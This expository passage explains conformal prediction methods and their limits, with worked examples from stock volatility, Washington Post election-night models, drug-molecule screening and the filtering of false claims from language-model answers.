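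This guarantee holds for any sequence of data and any prediction model, but the bound can take a long time to become informative. With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, it limits the gap between the miss rate and its target to about 0.09 after 2,000 steps and 0.009 after 20,000. For daily stock data, 2,000 steps are about eight years, after which the bound still allows a miss rate anywhere from 1% to 19%. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes roughly eighty years. Raising γ to 0.05 would shorten this to eight years, but three misses in a row could then take the level from 0.1 to below zero, where the interval is infinite.

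Actual performance was much better than this worst case. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility (the squared return) of 12 stocks with a standard financial model, which they refitted every day to the last 1,250 trading days. They measured coverage over moving windows of 500 days. With a fixed α, coverage strayed far from 90% on some stocks, and the intervals failed for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage varied no more than it would if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. Gibbs and Candès chose the four stocks in the paper's main plots because the fixed method clearly failed on them, so the plots exaggerate the typical benefit. The adaptive method still did well on all 12 stocks.

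The adaptive method's coverage also depends on the choice of conformity score. These results used the error divided by the predicted volatility, which keeps the scores comparable in calm and turbulent markets. When the score was the error alone, coverage varied much more widely.

In the same paper, Gibbs and Candès returned to the election and predicted one county at a time, from east to west. The fixed method's coverage dropped sharply when the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's stayed near 90%. But the adaptive method needed each county's result before the next prediction. Gibbs and Candès note that answers often arrive late or in large batches, which their method doesn't handle. A college that predicts final grades, for instance, would wait years to find out whether an interval was right.

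Choosing γ is also difficult because the theory suggests a larger value when the distribution changes faster, and nobody knows that speed in advance. Gibbs and Candès (2022), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, run several copies of the method with different values of γ. At each step they choose one copy's level at random, favouring the copies that have recently done best under the pinball loss. Older results count for less, so a copy with a large γ can quickly become the most likely choice after an abrupt change. They tested this on stock volatility and COVID-19 case counts and found that it adapted well to both. For the stocks, Candès reported the same results as for the original method, which suggests that γ = 0.005 had been a good choice.

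A more basic objection is that the guarantee concerns only long-run average coverage, which even a useless mix of infinite and empty sets can achieve. Bastani and colleagues raised a milder version of this concern about adaptive conformal inference, which could reach its target coverage by alternating between sets that are too large and too small. In their 2022 paper, Gibbs and Candès found no sign of such oscillation in experiments with the new algorithm. The long-run guarantee doesn't rule it out, so a user should check the sizes of the sets as well as the coverage.

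### How much coverage can a shift cost?

If the answers come too late and the density ratio is unknown, one can still give more weight to the calibration cases that seem most like the new one. In time series these are usually the recent ones. Barber and colleagues let the user fix weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 in advance, and proved that the loss of coverage is at most

Σ w̃ᵢ × d(R, Rⁱ), where w̃ᵢ = wᵢ / (1 + w₁ + … + wₙ).

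Here R is the list of all the scores, including the new one, and Rⁱ is the same list after the new case and case i trade places. The distance d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the data are exchangeable, a swap does not change the distribution of the scores, so every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds for any fixed weights. If all the weights are 1, the formula also limits how much coverage ordinary conformal prediction can lose, which helps explain why it often works on data that are only roughly exchangeable.

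Suppose the cases are independent and each has 0.99 times the weight of the next. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 in total variation per step, coverage falls at most two percentage points below the target. The bound is much weaker after a sudden change, allowing a loss of up to 37 points after 100 new cases and 5 points after 300. Giving old cases less weight would speed up the recovery, but it leaves less data for calibration and usually makes the intervals wider.

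The table shows coverage in the experiments by Barber and colleagues, which all used linear regression and a 90% target. In the last column, the regression also gives more weight to the cases that seem most relevant.

| Data | No weights | Weighted scores | Weighted scores and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with two sudden changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Simulation with gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
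| Australian electricity, 1996–1999 | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| US counties, Eastern time zone to the rest | 74.3% | 82.0% | 84.0% |

Weighting the model as well made the intervals shorter than the unweighted ones in the first three rows, because the model's predictions improved. When the researchers shuffled the electricity data, the unweighted method had 89.9% coverage, so its earlier shortfall came from the order of the data.

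Coverage for the counties remained well below 90%. Their weights depended on how similar two counties were in ethnicity, age, sex, income and education in 2016, and these characteristics evidently did not capture every difference between the East and the rest of the country.

No one could have used the bound to anticipate this on election night. Computing it requires the distances between the distributions of old and new cases, and the answers for the new cases are not yet known. One has to assume something about the shift, for instance that it is gradual. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, accordingly suggests giving more recent data higher weights. Barber and colleagues left open whether one could ever tell from the data that the loss is likely to be large.

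*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that when the shift is arbitrary and unknown, none of the extensions that start from a departure from exchangeability are reliable any longer. It points instead to the online approach of Gibbs and Candès, which has a weaker guarantee.

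## What has the work delivered in elections, drug discovery and language models?

On election night in November 2020, The Washington Post used conformal prediction to estimate the votes that counties had not yet reported. Stanford News' *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models* (2021) calls this the first real-world application of conformalized quantile regression. Lenny Bronner, a data scientist at the newspaper, developed the model with John Cherian, then a PhD student in statistics at Stanford. The newspaper also worked with Decision Desk HQ/0ptimus, according to *Election-Night Model* (2020), the notes to its published code.

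Candès told Strogatz in the Quanta Magazine interview that he had no first-hand experience of forecasting elections and was "just going to be a messenger". He said the general principles were in his group's papers, but Bronner and Cherian had done an enormous amount of work to make them usable.

### Forecasting votes already in the box

The Washington Post wanted to stop readers from misreading partial counts. "This tool is not designed to call races or predict outcomes," its director of engineering, Jeremy Bowers, said in Axios' *The Washington Post won't predict the election outcome* (2020). An early version had helped the newsroom during the Texas primary. Bernie Sanders led the count for the first half of the night, but the model showed several hours in advance that Joe Biden was ahead among the uncounted ballots.

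The first live test, in Virginia's 2019 legislative elections, used linear regression rather than conformal prediction. The model, described in *Predicting Elections using Live Data at The Washington Post* (Bronner, Johri and Bowers, 2020), predicted turnout in about 2,000 precincts and assumed that the errors were jointly normal. This required estimating how the errors in every pair of precincts vary together (about two million covariances) from at most four comparable past elections. The intervals were meant to cover 95% of precincts, but with three quarters of precincts reporting, they covered 86% in the House of Delegates races and 81% in the state Senate races.

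Bronner and colleagues suspected that the order of reporting was the cause. Rural precincts reported first, and turnout was probably unusually high in the urban precincts that reported later, where Democrats did well. The intervals also shrank faster than they should have as results arrived.

The 2020 model used conformal calibration, instead of assuming a normal distribution, to set the range for each county's change since 2016. Reporting order remained a problem because, as Gibbs and Candès note, large urban counties tend to report later than small rural ones. Bronner and Cherian therefore had to assume that a change since 2016 in one county would also appear in similar counties, and the guarantee depended on that assumption.

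Conformal prediction also doesn't directly give a range for a state's total, because its guarantee covers one county at a time. Suppose 25 counties are outstanding and the forecast for each is typically off by 1,000 votes. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the state total is off by about 5,000. If they are all in the same direction, it is off by 25,000. To combine the counties, the early model reverted to a normal distribution with the same correlation between every pair of counties, so the range for a state rested on a much stronger assumption than the range for a county.

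Bronner and Cherian tested the model on every presidential election since 1992 and, according to Stanford News, its predictions closely matched the results. The Washington Post's *elex-live-model*, a later version of the software, can also measure during election night how well the counties that have reported so far would have predicted the rest of the country in an earlier election. This can show that the early counties are unrepresentative, but it can't detect differences between them and the others that have arisen since that election. Staff can also leave out whole states, drop counties with implausible turnout and overrule the model's call in a state.

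In 2020 the model favoured Biden in Wisconsin, Michigan and Pennsylvania for several days while the count went on, and he won all three. Its ranges for Biden extended further above its estimates than below them, because results from suburban counties that had finished counting showed that he could do much better than the 2016 Democratic vote there but was unlikely to do worse.

The model performed well that night, but its results are weak evidence about coverage. The three states tend to swing together, so forecasting them correctly is closer to one success than to three, and a forecast can pick the right winner even if its interval is too narrow. A proper test would count how often the 90% intervals contained the final vote, over many counties, hours and elections.

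*Election modeling in 2024*, a poster by Cherian, Bronner and Candès for that year's presidential election, lists as a problem that the previous model "is unstable". It describes a replacement that makes two predictions of each county's margin. One comes from a regression on the county's previous vote, racial composition and education, fitted to counties that have finished counting. The other extrapolates from the county's own partial count, correcting for how margins in that state drift as the last ballots come in. The model averages the two, giving more weight to the one with the smaller error variance.

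Conformal prediction then estimates the whole distribution of errors for each type of county, using the group's method for conditional guarantees. To get a range for the state, the model repeatedly draws random errors from these distributions, refits the predictions and adds up the counties. The target is 90% coverage of the state's margin. Reaching it requires both the conformal theorem and a further assumption by Cherian and colleagues, that county errors are independent once the prediction rule has been fitted to the complete results. This assumption fails if polls or demographics miss something that shifts votes across a whole region. The failure would matter most early in the night, when only about 250 counties have finished.

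Bronner's team showed a shaded range without an average because researchers had told them that people who see an average ignore the uncertainty around it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Through a Live Elections Dashboard, Darkly*, tested whether live forecasts help readers, using their own Bayesian forecast during the 2024 election. Seeing live forecasts lowered belief that there was evidence of fraud by about 0.6 points on a six-point scale, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 1.1. Confidence in the count rose by about 0.4 points, though the interval just included zero. In interviews, some participants complained that the forecasts conveyed too much uncertainty at first.

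### Choosing which molecules to test

Candès told Strogatz that a drug company may own a library of 400 or 500 million compounds but can afford to test only a small fraction of them for binding to a target. A machine learning model can rank the rest. The company then needs to know how far down the ranking it can go before too many of the selected molecules turn out to be useless.

Ordinary prediction sets can be unreliable for selecting active molecules. In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) used a public dataset of 41,127 molecules screened for activity against HIV, of which about 3% are active. They built 90% prediction sets that contained either "active" alone or both "active" and "inactive", and selected the molecules whose sets contained "active" alone. About 80% of the selected molecules were inactive, and even with 99% sets, over 35% were. The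 sets had the promised coverage, but a set containing both labels is always correct, so all the errors were among the selected molecules.

Their solution starts from conformal p-values, which Candès had studied with Stephen Bates, Lihua Lei, Yaniv Romano and Matteo Sesia as a way to detect outliers. The p-value measures how unusual a new case is relative to the calibration cases. If 3 of 99 calibration cases are more unusual than the new one, its p-value is (3+1)/(99+1) = 0.04. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that p-values computed from one calibration set are positively dependent. Testing many cases at once creates many chances for error, and a standard correction for this works under positive dependence.

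For drug selection, the p-value measures how surprising the model's high score for a candidate molecule would be if the molecule were inactive. The version that worked best in their simulations counts the inactive calibration molecules that the model scored higher than the candidate, adds one, and divides by the total number of calibration molecules plus one. A small p-value means that hardly any inactive calibration molecules scored higher than the candidate.

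The second step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995. It controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected candidates that lack the property sought. Given m candidates and a permitted rate of q, the procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most qk/m, and selects the candidates with the k smallest p-values.

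If there are 99 calibration molecules, ten candidates and a permitted rate of 20%, the k-th smallest p-value has to be at most 0.02k.

| Candidate | Inactive calibration molecules scored higher | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 2nd | 1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3rd | 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 4th | 6 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 5th | 12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 6th to 10th | 24 or more | 0.25 or more | 0.12 to 0.20 |

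The procedure selects the first four. Roughly, this works because each candidate has at most an 8% chance of being inactive and still having a p-value of 0.08 or less. Among ten candidates, one therefore expects at most 0.8 such cases, which is 20% of the four selected. The full proof must account for the cutoff's dependence on the data.

The 8% follows from the usual rank argument, which applies to the candidate's true score. Because the true answer is unknown, the procedure uses the score that the candidate would have if it were inactive. For an inactive candidate, that is the true score, so its p-value is small no more often than it should be.

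This applies to the joint event that a candidate is inactive and has a small p-value. Among inactive candidates alone, small p-values can be more common than their size suggests. Jin and Candès give an example in which more than 9% of the candidates without the property have a p-value below 0.05. Anyone who treats these as ordinary p-values for single molecules will be overconfident.

On the HIV data, they trained a small neural network on 60% of the molecules, calibrated on 20%, and selected from the remaining 20% (about 8,200 molecules). The table gives averages over 100 random splits.

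| Permitted false discovery rate | Observed rate | Share of active molecules found | Molecules selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.6% | 7.9% | 26.5 |
| 20% | 19.6% | 17.4% | 64.2 |
| 50% | 49.5% | 41.0% | 240 |

At the 20% level, about 52 of the 64 selected molecules were active, while a random choice of 64 would contain about two. But the list missed more than four fifths of the active molecules. A better model could find more, since Jin and Candès trained theirs only briefly so that it would run on ordinary processors. They also applied the method to 215 job applicants, and its error rates also stayed within the permitted limits there. In that test, "qualified" meant that the applicant had received an offer, so the method would reproduce any mistakes in the recruiters' past decisions.

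Candès told Strogatz that with this approach "you're guaranteed that 80%" of the selected molecules are of interest. The theorem guarantees only that the share of errors is at most 20% on average over repeated screens. An empty list counts as having no errors, so if half of a company's screens selected nothing, the lists from the other half could be 40% wrong on average without breaking the guarantee. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) lists this reliance on averages among the limitations of existing methods. An average is adequate for a company that screens hundreds of targets a year, but a company committing its budget to a single list needs a bound on the errors in that list.

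The method also requires the calibration molecules and the candidates to be exchangeable. Unlike a newspaper, a company can ensure this by picking molecules at random from its library, testing them and using the results for calibration. The assumption fails if chemists tested the molecules they liked best, or if the company moves to a target that the calibration data do not cover. The published tests used molecules whose activity was already known, split at random, so they confirm the theorem under favourable conditions but don't show how well its guarantee holds in a working laboratory.

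A list with few false discoveries can still waste money if it contains many near copies of one compound. Removing the copies afterwards can raise the proportion of false discoveries. For example, a list might have two inactive molecules and eight active ones, six of which are almost identical. Keeping only one of those six leaves five molecules and raises the inactive share from 20% to 40%.

In *Diversifying conformal selections* (2025), Nair, Jin, Candès and colleagues therefore make diversity part of the selection. Their method uses e-values, an alternative to p-values in which larger numbers mean stronger evidence. There are many valid sets of e-values, each corresponding to a different point at which to stop a sequential procedure. The method uses optimal stopping theory, the mathematics of deciding when to stop, to find the set that gives the selection roughly the highest expected diversity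 while still controlling the false discovery rate. They tested it on hiring and drug data.

*ACS* (2025) objects that this requires complex recursive optimization. Its method screens out candidates one by one and updates the ranking as it goes. If it has already excluded many drugs of one type, it can favour the remaining drugs of that type. The user sets how much weight to give to variety versus the number of good candidates found.

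### Removing false claims from a language model's answer

Researchers have used conformal prediction to delete the parts of a language model's answer that are likely to be false, because there is no obvious interval or short list of labels to put around such an answer. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto, also at Stanford, proposed this in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024).

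Their method splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a confidence score, for instance by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often the claim recurs. An annotator marks every claim in the answers to a set of calibration questions as true or false. An answer's conformity score is the highest confidence score among its false claims. The method computes q from these conformity scores as usual, with a 90% target, and deletes every claim in a new answer that has a confidence score of q or lower. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the chance that all the remaining claims are true is at least 90%.

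Suppose q is 0.8 and a medical answer contains four claims with confidence 0.95, 0.85, 0.6 and 0.4. The filter keeps the first two and deletes the others, even if all four are true. A single confident falsehood gives a calibration answer a high score, so if more than a tenth of the answers contain one, q is high and the filter deletes a lot of accurate text. The guarantee is also marginal, so a filter can be right for 90% of biographies overall but much less often for those of obscure people, about whom models make more mistakes.

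Cherian, Gibbs and Candès addressed both problems in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024). They used the group's method for conditional guarantees to let the threshold depend on the question, so that the stated probability holds across a chosen list of topics. They also let the probability vary, so if a 90% guarantee would require deleting most of an answer, the system can keep more of it and state a lower probability, such as 70%. Finally, they trained the confidence score so that filtering would keep as many claims as possible, by calculating how small changes in the score would alter the conformal threshold. In tests on biographies and medical questions, these changes kept more of the answers while the stated probabilities remained accurate.

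A variable guarantee is more useful than an empty answer, and it doesn't mislead users as long as they see the number. But someone who receives a 70% guarantee on a medical question may still need to check every claim, since the filter doesn't identify any errors that remain.

What counts as true also depends on who labelled the calibration claims. Checking thousands of claims by hand is expensive, so researchers often have another language model label them using a reference text. If that model misses a false claim in 5% of the filtered answers, a 90% guarantee about its labels is only an 85% guarantee about the facts. A true sentence about a drug's benefits may also mislead readers if the filter has removed the warning that followed it.

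Exchangeability is harder to ensure with language models than with a molecule library. Users can ask anything, their questions change with the news, and updating the model changes the distribution of its errors. Each of these requires new labeled calibration data.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or sending messages, would need a different design. A filter can delete a false sentence before anyone reads it, but a message can't be taken back once the agent has sent it, so the check would have to come before each action. The situation at each step also depends on the agent's earlier actions, so single steps are not exchangeable with one another. Whole tasks could be exchangeable if the calibration tasks and the new ones come from the same source, but labelling each example would then mean judging an entire task, which takes far more work than judging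 a claim.
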